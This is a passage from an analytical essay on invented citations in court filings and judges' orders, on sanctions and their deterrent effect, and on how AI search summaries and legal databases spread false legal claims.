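On 8 June 2026 Aycock removed all four from the case and referred them to their state bars. She fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500 and barred both from her court for two years. Ridgeway and McClinton, whom she found careless rather than dishonest, paid $1,000 each. (The ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* swaps the two larger fines.) Both clients had sixty days to find new lawyers, and the trial set for March had already been cancelled.

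Williams argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, and quoted another judge who had called such accuracy a "stroke of pure luck". This is a sensible rule for penalties, because a lawyer who has not read any cases does not know whether the statement is right, but it need not determine who wins the dispute. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these cases, told AFP that some lawyers still win "because they were right on the merits". AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

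### What judges weigh

The harshest of the 2026 appellate rulings came from the Sixth Circuit in March. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) wrote that three appeals about a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, contained, by a conservative count, more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The court ordered the lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to supply a copy of every cited authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis with the quoted words highlighted. It also asked them who had written the briefs, whether they had used generative AI, and how they had checked the citations.

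The two lawyers refused to answer the court's order. They called it "void on its face" because a clerk, not a judge, had signed it, and they accused the court of harassment. The judges therefore never established whether AI was involved. They ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, and ordered the two together to pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs in all three appeals.

Rule 38 of the appeal rules let the judges award fees and costs because the appeals were frivolous, that is, they had no serious legal basis. Bush explained that a lawyer's arguments can make an appeal frivolous even if a better lawyer could have found a respectable one. The rule does not allow fines, so the judges imposed those under the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings, which requires bad faith or something close to it.

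The judges chose $15,000 partly because the misconduct covered three appeals. They also held it against the lawyers that they were already appealing penalties for earlier misconduct, had both been disciplined by other courts for dishonesty, had defied the order, and had shown contempt for the court in their replies. The sum is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary lawyer would pay for one false citation. The judges did not penalise the client, because they had no evidence that he had taken part.

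Judges can also remove a lawyer and award costs without imposing a large fine. A federal judge did this in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after a California lawyer relied on fictitious cases and holdings in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

| Case | What counted for or against the lawyer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut wage suit, 2025 | Showed remorse | $500 |
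| *Fletcher*, 2026 | Was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Lnu*, 2026 | Did not disclose AI use when correcting the brief | $2,500 each and six months' suspension |
| Massachusetts insurance suit, 2026 | False citations in three filings | Removal and up to $10,000 in costs |
| *Whiting*, 2026 | Refused to explain, had been disciplined before | $15,000 each, fees and double costs |
| *Flycatcher*, 2026 | Two more false filings after a warning | Default judgment against the client and nearly $39,000 in fees |
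| *Couvrette*, 2025–26 | Hid the problem while correcting it | $110,204 |

The *Couvrette* figure is the largest Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer. Vaquill's count includes both fines and fee awards, and the median was $3,000.

### Who appears in the counts

Most statistics on these cases come from a database that Charlotin maintains. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions from courts and tribunals around the world, 1,492 of them American. As of 19 October, Demir counted 933 entries with a misused real authority, or 42% of the list.

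| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 |

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions in which somebody alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, an exception Charlotin calls a judgment call. The list omits errors that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer corrected before a judge wrote about them. Charlotin told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

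The total number of entries is higher than the number of lawyers whom courts have punished, though people sometimes treat the two as the same. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the American entries involve self-represented litigants and 587 involve lawyers. Of those 587, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, so at least 313 record neither. Many of the decisions contain only a warning.

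Self-represented litigants can also face serious consequences. In a 2023 case in Maine, the court dismissed a litigant's complaint and ordered them to pay fees and costs. The same year, an appeal court in Western Australia imposed no penalty on a man whose appeal cited fictitious authorities. It dismissed the appeal, but the appeal had no merit anyway, so the false citations may not have affected the result.

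It is often uncertain whether AI caused an error. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer could not explain them but said she had not used generative AI to write that part. The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where the cases came from. A separate database run by Axis Intelligence still listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). In Charlotin's database, 321 of the 587 entries for American lawyers give the AI tool only as "Implied". Charlotin also offers an automatic reference checker developed from his database, which gives him a commercial interest in the problem, though anyone can check his entries against the decisions.

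In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn used the database to find out which lawyers get caught. She read the orders in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 and looked up the size of each firm. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

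Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices have heavy caseloads and little support, which is plausible. But small practices are very common in the United States, so they would make up much of any list of these cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. To show that they err more often, one would need to know what share of court filings they write. Large firms may also catch more errors internally, or settle them with an apology before a judge writes an opinion. The database now has about five times as many American lawyer cases as she studied, so her sample is dated.

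In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list. It had 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and reached 100 on 28 October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people or companies without a lawyer, a group that includes lawyers representing themselves. Lawyers acting for clients account for 18%, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals, where many people represent themselves, have the largest share of entries, at 24%.

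Lee warns that being on the list does not prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The two counts cover different places and periods, and the Bureau's includes a case that did not involve false citations, in which a police officer used Copilot to write a victim's statement.

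### Do sanctions deter?

In *Whiting*, Bush wrote that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate", citing the continuous stream of new cases as evidence. Rule 11 limits a penalty to what is enough to deter the same conduct by that lawyer and others in a similar position, so a judge who thinks $3,000 fines do not deter has a reason to impose larger ones.

The number of cases has certainly grown. Vaquill counted 4 American decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to early October. But this growth could occur even while fines were making lawyers more careful. Here is an invented example:

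| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs drafted with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share containing a false citation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of those that a court discovers and discusses | 10% | 20% |
| Cases in the database | 100 | 400 |

In this example, each AI-drafted brief is half as likely to contain a false citation in the second year, but the database shows four times as many cases. This is because four times as many briefs use AI, and courts catch twice as large a share of the briefs with false citations. Real courts probably look harder now too. Opponents know what a fake citation looks like, citation-checking software is cheap, and judges who would once have ignored an untraceable case may now write an opinion about it. Charlotin's database is also well known, so people are more likely to send him new decisions.

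The number of false citations could also rise because the tools get worse. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than GPT-4o, so lawyers who checked citations as carefully as before would still have filed more false ones.

Repeat offenders are better evidence that penalties sometimes fail. Wilson apologised to Aycock on 20 January 2026. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and that court sanctioned her in April. Aycock could not consider this when setting the penalty but concluded that the apology had been insincere. Wilson had not yet been fined when she filed the documents, so her case shows that a public hearing did not deter her but is weaker evidence about whether fines deter. Feldman had also received only warnings.

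Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers who appeared in more than one of her 114 cases. One of them had four cases within thirty days, probably too soon for a penalty in one to have affected the others. The low number of repeats might mean that most lawyers learn from being caught, or that nobody caught them again. It is not possible to tell which from a study covering little more than two years, especially since most of its cases were recent.

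Modest fines may do little by themselves. If one in fifty briefs with a false citation led to a $3,000 penalty, the average penalty would be $60 per bad brief, far less than a lawyer charges for an hour of checking. The one-in-fifty figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension, which many lawyers probably fear more than the fine. Still, it suggests that catching more errors could deter lawyers as effectively as raising fines. Neither will deter lawyers who do not realise that a brief contains AI output, like the local lawyers in *Withers*, unless fear of a penalty makes them check everything they sign.

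Researchers could settle much of this by auditing a random sample of briefs every year, including some from before ChatGPT, and checking every citation. That would measure how often briefs contain false citations, regardless of how closely judges check them. Comparing the audit with published decisions would show what share of the errors courts catch. To separate the effect of careless checking from that of wider AI use, researchers would also need to know how many of the briefs were written with AI's help, perhaps from confidential surveys of the lawyers.

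The audits would need large samples. Suppose an audit of 2,000 briefs found false citations in 20, and an audit of the same size the next year found them in 10. If the underlying rate had not changed, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time. With 10,000 briefs a year, a fall from 100 to 50 would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Software could do the initial lookup, so that people would examine only the citations it could not match.

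A clear fall in false citations would not show that penalties had caused it, since better tools or training could have the same effect. Researchers could test this by comparing courts that began imposing heavy penalties with similar courts that did not, using audits from before and after the change. Counting reported cases would not work, because a judge who has just become strict about false citations will probably also find more of them.

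## Errors in judges' own orders

Judges have issued rulings containing the same kinds of false citations they fine lawyers for. Sometimes the text comes from one of the parties. In many US courts, a judge who has decided a motion asks the winning lawyer to draft the order and signs the draft if it looks right. This saves time, but whatever the lawyer cited becomes part of the court's reasoning. In other cases, the judge's staff use a language model. Federal judges rely on law clerks, often recent graduates, and on student interns to research and draft opinions.

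### An order the winning side drafted

A Georgia judge refused to reopen a divorce in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Sufyan Esaam had filed for the divorce in April 2022. His wife, Nimat Shahid, said she had moved to Texas after they separated. He served her by publication, which means printing a public notice instead of delivering the papers to her. This is allowed only if the person suing has made a diligent effort to find the other. The court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 Shahid asked it to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. The judge held a hearing before issuing the order.

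In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have written the trial court's order. Lynch had already cited the order's two apparently invented cases in her response to Shahid's petition, along with five others that also seem to be invented. The trial court could therefore have looked up the two cases when it received her response and again before it issued the order.

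Shahid pointed out the fictitious cases in her application for permission to appeal and again in her brief. Lynch ignored the point in her answering brief and cited 15 cases, of which seven were fictitious and four were real but irrelevant. Lynch used one of the fictitious cases to ask for legal fees that Georgia's appeals courts had for more than thirty years refused to allow under that statute.

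Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law, and Esaam's side argued that the court therefore could not review the judge's findings. Watkins held that the two fake cases rebutted the presumption. The appeals court might well have upheld an order that reached the same result without citing any cases.

On 30 June 2025 the appeals court vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It did not decide whether Esaam had looked hard enough for his wife, so Shahid still had to argue her case at the new hearing. The court ordered Lynch to pay her $2,500, the most its rules allowed. The appeals judges made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order, and could only speculate that Lynch had used AI for her brief.

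### The CorMedix opinion

On the same day, Judge Julien Neals of the federal trial court in New Jersey issued an opinion denying a request by CorMedix, a drug company, to dismiss a shareholder suit. The shareholders alleged that the company and its executives had misled them about the prospects of DefenCath, a solution meant to reduce infections from catheters. A suit like this can go ahead only if the complaint supports a strong inference of "scienter", meaning that the defendants knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true.

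On 22 July Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, sent Neals a letter listing errors in the opinion. Three of them concerned the outcomes of earlier cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

| Case | Neals's account | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Dang v. Amarin* | Applied a doctrine that lets courts assume a company knows about problems with its main products | Rejected that argument and dismissed the complaint |
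| *Intelligroup* | Held executives' signed certifications to be misstatements, because they knew of serious control failures | Declined to infer knowledge from the certifications and dismissed the suit |
| *Stichting Pensioenfonds v. Verizon* | Found in New York in 2021 that access to internal emails supported scienter | Apparently a New Jersey decision of 2025, which dismissed the suit and did not discuss internal emails |

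All three mistakes presented a company's victory as support for shareholders. The invented quotations, such as "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive," also favor shareholders.

Neals's opinion also attributed two invented quotations to the defendants. In one, CorMedix's chief executive supposedly said publicly that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Errors of this kind may be the most serious in the opinion, because the suit was about whether the executives had lied, and the quotation made it appear that one of them had made a false statement.

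The cited cases seem to be real, as Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* noted. Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* overstated the errors by including "nonexistent case citations" among them. Checking only whether each case existed would have missed nearly all the errors Lichtman's letter identified.

Lichtman did not ask Neals to reconsider the result. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day in a short order that gave no cause beyond error (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion*, 2025). In his replacement opinion, issued on 19 August, he again refused to dismiss the suit (Neals, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc*, 2025). This is only weak evidence that the errors had not determined the result, because the same judge was reviewing a conclusion he had already published.

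Neals (2025) explained the errors in October, after Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent him eight questions. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, which broke both the judge's rules and the law school's. The court then released an early draft by mistake, before it had gone through the usual reviews, which include cite-checking software. The episode therefore does not show whether those reviews would have caught the errors.

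Grassley (2025) also complained, incorrectly, that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. In a footnote on page 10, the court acknowledges that it had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft.

### The shareholders who cited it

Neals's first opinion was public for 23 days, long enough for lawyers in another suit to use it. Shareholders of Outlook Therapeutics, which was developing an eye drug, had sued the company in the same New Jersey court in November 2023, alleging that it had hidden weak evidence for the drug and poor control over its manufacture. The opinion was useful to them because it let a similar suit continue, in which CorMedix's shareholders alleged that their company had concealed manufacturing problems before regulators refused to approve its drug.

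Their lawyers cited Neals's opinion as supplemental authority, which normally means a ruling that a party points out to the judge after filing its main brief. The opinion did not bind the judge in the Outlook case, but the judge could still have found it persuasive.

Outlook's lawyers, from the firm Cooley, checked the opinion and objected that it "contains pervasive and material inaccuracies", Above the Law reported. Lichtman's later letter to Neals mentions that the problems had already come up in the Outlook suit, so lawyers with no part in the CorMedix case were the first to challenge the opinion publicly. They may have alerted CorMedix's lawyers, but this is not clear from the letter.

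The shareholders' lawyers told Bloomberg Law they would withdraw the notice citing the opinion, according to the ABA Journal. Outlook Therapeutics disclosed in its annual report, filed on 19 December 2025, that a motion to dismiss the shareholders' second amended complaint was still pending. By then the shareholders could instead cite Neals's August opinion, which reached the same result.

The citation is known only to have caused some extra work for both sides. An ordinary citation check would not have prevented this, because the CorMedix opinion was real and recent and reached the result the shareholders described in their notice. To find the errors, a checker would also have had to open the cases that Neals cited. If Outlook's lawyers had not done so, the next judge might have repeated Neals's account of *Dang* in a second ruling, and later lawyers could have cited both.

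### Judge Wingate's replaced order

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in southern Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in education. He did so through a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that a judge can make before hearing the full case. Two days later the state attorney general's office pointed out that the order referred to parties and allegations that were not in the lawsuit. The order also relied on nonexistent declarations (sworn written statements) by four people and quoted words that were not in the state law, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

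Wingate replaced the order on 23 July, the day Neals withdrew his opinion. The new version was stamped with the original date, 20 July. The attorney general's office asked Wingate to explain the errors and put the first version back on the docket, the court's public record of the case. Press reports had already repeated the false passages, and readers could no longer see their source. Wingate refused both requests, ruling that nothing required a court to preserve an order it had corrected, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Won’t Clarify How Opinion Came To Include Errors* (2025).

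When Grassley asked about the errors, Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order by summarising public documents in the case. He said the court had then posted an early draft that had not gone through final review. The order's invented declarations were errors about the documents the tool was supposed to summarise.

Both judges defended removing the faulty text, saying they did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to rely on it in future cases. Marking every page of the old version "withdrawn" would have addressed this reasonable concern while letting readers see what had changed. The removal was also incomplete, because copies of both rulings remained attached to the parties' own filings.

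### Why a false order is harder to put right

Unlike a lawyer's brief, an order has legal force as soon as the judge issues it, even if its reasons are false. The Mississippi order stopped the state from enforcing a law, and the Georgia order left in place a divorce judgment that Shahid said she had never had a chance to contest.

There are also fewer people who can correct an order. A brief normally has an opponent looking for faults and a judge who has to decide whether to accept it. Once the judge has ruled, the winner has little reason to complain, and in a case like Shahid's the winner's lawyer may have written the false passage. Outsiders can notice a mistake, as Outlook's lawyers did, but usually only a party can appeal. Even a party may have to wait, because a US federal court's refusal to dismiss a suit normally can't be appealed until the case ends. If CorMedix had settled before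 then, an appeals court might never have looked at the opinion.

Readers also tend to trust a judge's account of a case more than a lawyer's. Grassley argued that federal judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. He added in a later statement, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, that judges can't blame interns or clerks, just as lawyers can't blame paralegals. Neither judge paid a fine, but Bruce Green, who teaches legal ethics at Fordham, told Bloomberg Law that judges can face sanctions for such errors under ethics rules requiring competence and diligence.

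Courts corrected all three rulings. Wingate replaced his order within three days, and Neals withdrew his a day after receiving Lichtman's letter. Shahid waited longest, twenty months from her petition to the appeals court's decision. None of the three rulings came from an appeals court, so no other court had to follow them.

But these cases don't show how often courts miss such errors, because they became known only when someone found the errors. CorMedix had a large law firm, and Mississippi had government lawyers who knew their own statute. Shahid persuaded an appeals court to hear her case. Someone who loses without a lawyer, or who never appears in court, is much less likely to look up the cases in the order. Three discoveries would suggest three or four faulty orders in all if losing parties find nine in ten of these errors, but about 300 if they find one in a hundred. As with briefs,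 auditing a random sample of orders would give a better estimate. In October 2025 the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, told the Senate that it did not systematically track even the cases in which judges had acted over suspected AI use in filings.

### Checks on staff and proposed orders

Eight days after the two withdrawals, the federal courts issued interim guidance on AI for judges and their staff, written by a task force set up earlier that year. The guidance permits the use of AI but cautions against leaving decisions to it. It recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it. It also encourages each court to define which tasks its approved tools may be used for. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes these as suggestions to use until it has a permanent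 policy.

The two judges adopted firmer measures in their own offices:

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | A written ban on generative AI for researching or drafting opinions, replacing a spoken one | No new ban mentioned |
| Review | A stricter version of the existing review by several people | A second law clerk independently reviews every draft before the judge sees it |
| Sources | Clerks verify the results of the cite-checking software | Staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft |

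Neals's ban was already in place when the intern broke it, so putting it in writing may make it clearer but not much easier to enforce. Its limits are also hard to define. Neals exempts ordinary research tools because many now have AI features that users can't avoid. Other judges and law professors thought the ban was a mistake and argued that courts would gain more by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

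In both episodes, somebody released an unfinished draft. Wingate's printouts address that problem, because a draft without its cases attached is visibly unfinished and whoever posts rulings can refuse to post it. However, the printouts would not have exposed the invented declarations in his own order. To catch those, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the documents filed in the case. The clerk also has to compare any quotation from a statute with the official text.

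A ban on AI for clerks and interns would not have helped Shahid, because the other side's lawyer apparently drafted the order in her case. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts does not mention proposed orders in its account of the interim guidance. A judge could apply Wingate's rule to them by requiring the lawyer who drafts an order to attach a copy of every cited case from a recognised database. Lynch could not have attached copies of the two invented cases. The judge could also wait a few days before signing so that the losing side can object. That would help most when the losing side has a lawyer; otherwise, the judge's staff would still have to look up the cases.

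## How errors spread through databases, commentary and search

Google often shows a short answer, written by a language model from web pages, above its ordinary results. In 2026 a search for "Pennsylvania AI disclosure lawyers" produced an answer that listed "mandatory disclosure" of generative AI in court filings among the state's key developments. Adding "August 2024" to the search produced the firmer claim that Pennsylvania "mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions". Pennsylvania has no such statewide rule, as Above the Law reported in *Google's AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules*.

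### Tracing the Pennsylvania rule

Pennsylvania does have an advisory opinion and several narrower rules, which somebody could have mistaken for a statewide one.

| Source | Whom it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200 of two bar associations, May 2024 | Lawyers, as advice only | Checking every AI-generated citation against the original, among other things |
| State Supreme Court's interim policy, in effect since December 2025 | Judges and court staff | Responsibility for the accuracy of AI-generated material they use |
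| Butler County order, in effect since 21 October 2024 | Anyone filing in that county's trial court | An affidavit about generative AI with each filing |
| Order of a federal magistrate judge, November 2025 | Lawyers and self-represented litigants in the case before her | Naming the tool and the parts it wrote, and certifying that a person checked them |

The first row comes from Legal AI Governance's *Pennsylvania*, a page in an online tracker of state rules. The other rows draw on Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Justices Issue Rules on AI Use for State’s Courts* (2025), JD Supra's *Butler County, Pennsylvania Court Filings to Require Generative AI Affidavit*, and a list of court orders kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Legal Practice*, a guide from the law firm Montgomery McCracken, also states that no statewide disclosure rule exists.

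Brian Alenduff, the consultant who maintains the tracker, traced Google's answer to a blog post by Paxton, a company that sells an AI legal assistant. Paxton's *2025 State Bar Guidance on Legal AI* (2025) lists Pennsylvania as a state that "mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions", starting in August 2024. The post gives no source for this, although it advises law firms to check all legal citations and summaries against primary sources. Another site, Twinladder, repeats Paxton's wording.

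Google listed the Paxton post among the sources for its answer, and the two share ten consecutive words, so the answer very likely came from the post or from a page with the same wording. The matching date is weaker evidence because the person searching had typed it in. Nobody has shown whether Twinladder copied Paxton or Google's answer.

The source of Paxton's claim is unclear. A language model may have made it up, or a person may have misread one of the narrower rules. Butler County's order is a possible source because it does require a statement about AI with every filing. But Paxton's post does not mention the county, and the order took effect in October, not August.

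Google's software accurately repeated an error in its source. If a person made that error, no model invented anything. In Magesh and colleagues' terms, the answer was grounded but incorrect. A citation checker that compared the answer with the linked page would have approved it.

A lawyer who believed the false rule would probably only have made an unnecessary disclosure. The opposite mistake could be worse, because someone who learns that there is no statewide rule and stops looking could file in Butler County without the required affidavit.

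One false page can be enough to start this process. The journalist Thomas Germain published a fake article that named him the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours Google's AI answers and its Gemini app were repeating the claim, and ChatGPT repeated it too, according to Attorney at Law Magazine's *The Legal Content Ouroboros*. Germain's test is better evidence of cause than the Pennsylvania case, because he knew he had invented the claim and where he had published it. But his claim was also easy to spread, since presumably no other pages about his hot-dog eating contradicted it. In the Pennsylvania case, Google's software produced the false version even though Above the Law found that the ordinary search results below the answer were enough to cast doubt on it.

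### What Westlaw and Lexis did with *Varghese*

Legal databases are much more selective than web search, but they have also taken in false material. When Judge Castel penalised the lawyers in *Mata* in June 2023, he attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an appendix, with a do-not-cite watermark on every page. Westlaw and Lexis load published rulings as searchable text, and according to UNC Law Library, both at first loaded all of *Varghese* and turned its citations into links.

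Within a few days the companies had replaced the text of the fake opinion with a picture of it and added a warning. A lawyer can still read the picture, but a word search will not find sentences from it, and its citations are not clickable. This preserves the evidence of what the lawyers filed while making the opinion hard to mistake for law.

The databases now put a warning on any decision that discusses invented citations. In March 2026, Westlaw's note on *Hatch v. College Ave Student Loans* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) stated that some citations "are incorrect or do not actually exist". By June, the standard note instead called such citations "unverified" and "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel", and added that they were "not attributable to the Court". The newer wording is less clear about whether the cases exist and includes a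 guess about the cause. It would also be wrong on an order like the one in *Shahid*, where the court itself had relied on fake cases.

In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a notice marked with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. Lexis planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it: an invented citation, a real citation with an invented case name, or an invented quotation or holding. This would be more useful than a general warning, because most decisions with a warning also cite many real cases.

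Links are a harder problem, because the software that creates them can connect a fake case name to whatever real opinion is at the cited volume and page. LexisNexis (2025) wrote in August 2025 that its citator, Shepard's, focuses on ensuring that unverified citations get no links. In June 2026, UNC Law Library reported that both databases had still occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at the same volume and page. Lexis's new system is supposed to prevent this.

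On 5 June 2026 Lexis had warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, so at least 92 decisions with a warning on Lexis had none on Westlaw. Westlaw's warning may also take a day or two to appear after a decision is added, so a lawyer who sees no warning still has to check.

*Varghese* itself has hardly spread in court opinions. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Shepard's and 265 times according to KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, but only one had cited *Varghese*. Chief Judge Elrod mentioned it in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* while describing the danger of invented cases.

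This is encouraging evidence that clear labelling can limit the spread of an error, but *Varghese* is an unusually favourable example. It is probably the best-known fake case, and a judge exposed it in the same document that put it into the databases. Lawyers might have avoided it without any label. The citators count only citations by courts, so the figure leaves out briefs, websites and chatbot answers. A fairer test would follow a few hundred obscure fake cases, some with warnings and some without, and count how often each reappears.

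A label also has to wait until somebody finds the error. The CorMedix opinion had no warning when lawyers in another suit cited it.

### What repeated misprints reveal

People were copying citations without checking them long before language models. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how often this happened, using only the misprints in citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Other papers had cited it about 4,300 times, and 196 of those citations misprinted the volume, page or year.

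There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. A four-digit page number can be misprinted in thousands of ways, so two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. When the same wrong number appears repeatedly, most of the writers who used it must have copied it.

The simplest version of the calculation gives everyone the benefit of the doubt. Assume that the first person to make each misprint had looked at the original paper and mistyped the reference. That accounts for 45 of the 196. The other 151 repeated a mistake that somebody else had already made, so they copied:

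45 ÷ 196 = 23% who may have used the original

151 ÷ 196 = 77% who copied

Most of the 4,300 citations had no misprint, and a correct citation doesn't show whether its author copied it. The researchers assumed that these authors behaved like the others. They then built a model in which each new author either consults the original or copies the reference from an earlier paper, and occasionally adds a new misprint either way. If N is the total number of citations, T the number with misprints and D the number of different misprints, the share who consulted the original is

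R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D)

For this paper, that is 0.23 × 4,104 ÷ 4,255, or about 22%. Early authors had few misprints to copy, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 17%.

*Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up by Simkin and Roychowdhury, covered twelve well-known physics papers. The simple ratio ranged from 12% to 58%, and they concluded that authors copy about 70% to 90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

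The follow-up also addressed several objections. Some misprints, such as swapping two neighbouring digits, are more likely than others. But even a misprint that made up one in fifty of all mistakes should have appeared only about four times among the 196, and one appeared 78 times. Some repeats came from authors reusing their own earlier reference lists, and removing those raises the 23% to 29%. The citation database had also introduced errors. When the researchers opened 88 of the papers it listed as containing a misprint, 16 had the reference right.

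The biggest uncertainty is whether people who copied a reference had also read the paper. The misprints show only where they got the reference, and somebody can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from another paper to save typing. The title *Read before you cite!* suggests that most authors had not read the work, which the misprints alone can't establish.

A repeated error may also come from a single shared source. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *GHOSTCITE* that 16 papers at leading AI conferences gave the same wrong title for a paper called AugMix. They traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Each group of authors could have copied it from there independently, without using a language model. In the same study, 39 of 94 researchers surveyed admitted pasting in references without checking them.

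A similar analysis applies to the Pennsylvania claim. If the rule were real, many sites would probably describe it in different words and give the number of the order that created it. When several sites use the same unusual phrase and none gives a rule number, they probably have a common source.

### How repetition turned a suggestion into a fact

A misprint in a citation is harmless if the reader can still find the paper. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied a more serious problem, the way a scientific claim spreads through citations. Researchers had suggested that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed this claim and mapped the 675 citations among them.

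Ten of the papers contained the most important experimental evidence. Four of them, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence, although nobody had refuted the other six.

Review articles made the imbalance worse. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of references that lead from one paper to another. If a review cites four experiments from one laboratory and ten later papers cite the review, there are 40 paths from the later papers to the experiments, although the evidence still comes from those four experiments. The real network had 220,553 supportive paths by 2007, and 63% of them ran through a single review article that contained no new data.

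The wording also became more certain as authors repeated the claim. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the unqualified statement that the deposits come before other damage. Across the network, authors used 37 citations to support statements about this timing. Nine of those were, in legal terms, misgrounded, because they cited papers that did not discuss timing.

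Greenberg's study covers one claim in one field, and he classified the citations himself, although a colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers. The pattern of citations also cannot show whether the claim is true. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar citation network about surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. Supporters of the operation cited one another heavily, while an article questioning its effectiveness received only two citations.

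### Invented references in research papers

Language models have invented references to works that never existed. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many of these references have reached the scientific literature. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three hold preprints, which are papers posted before formal review: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for social science, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published medical and biological papers.

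The researchers searched for each title in two large academic databases and matched 95.1% of the references. From the rest, they used a language model to set aside those that were not academic works. They then cleaned up the remaining titles, searched again, and looked for any still unmatched in Google Scholar.

A title that the researchers could not find may have been a real but obscure work, or the software may have misread it. Such failures happened before language models too, at a fairly steady rate until late 2022, so the researchers used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess above it. If 10 references in 1,000 had always been untraceable and the number rose to 14, they would attribute four to language models but could not tell which four.

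By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

| Archive | Excess untraceable references |
|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% |
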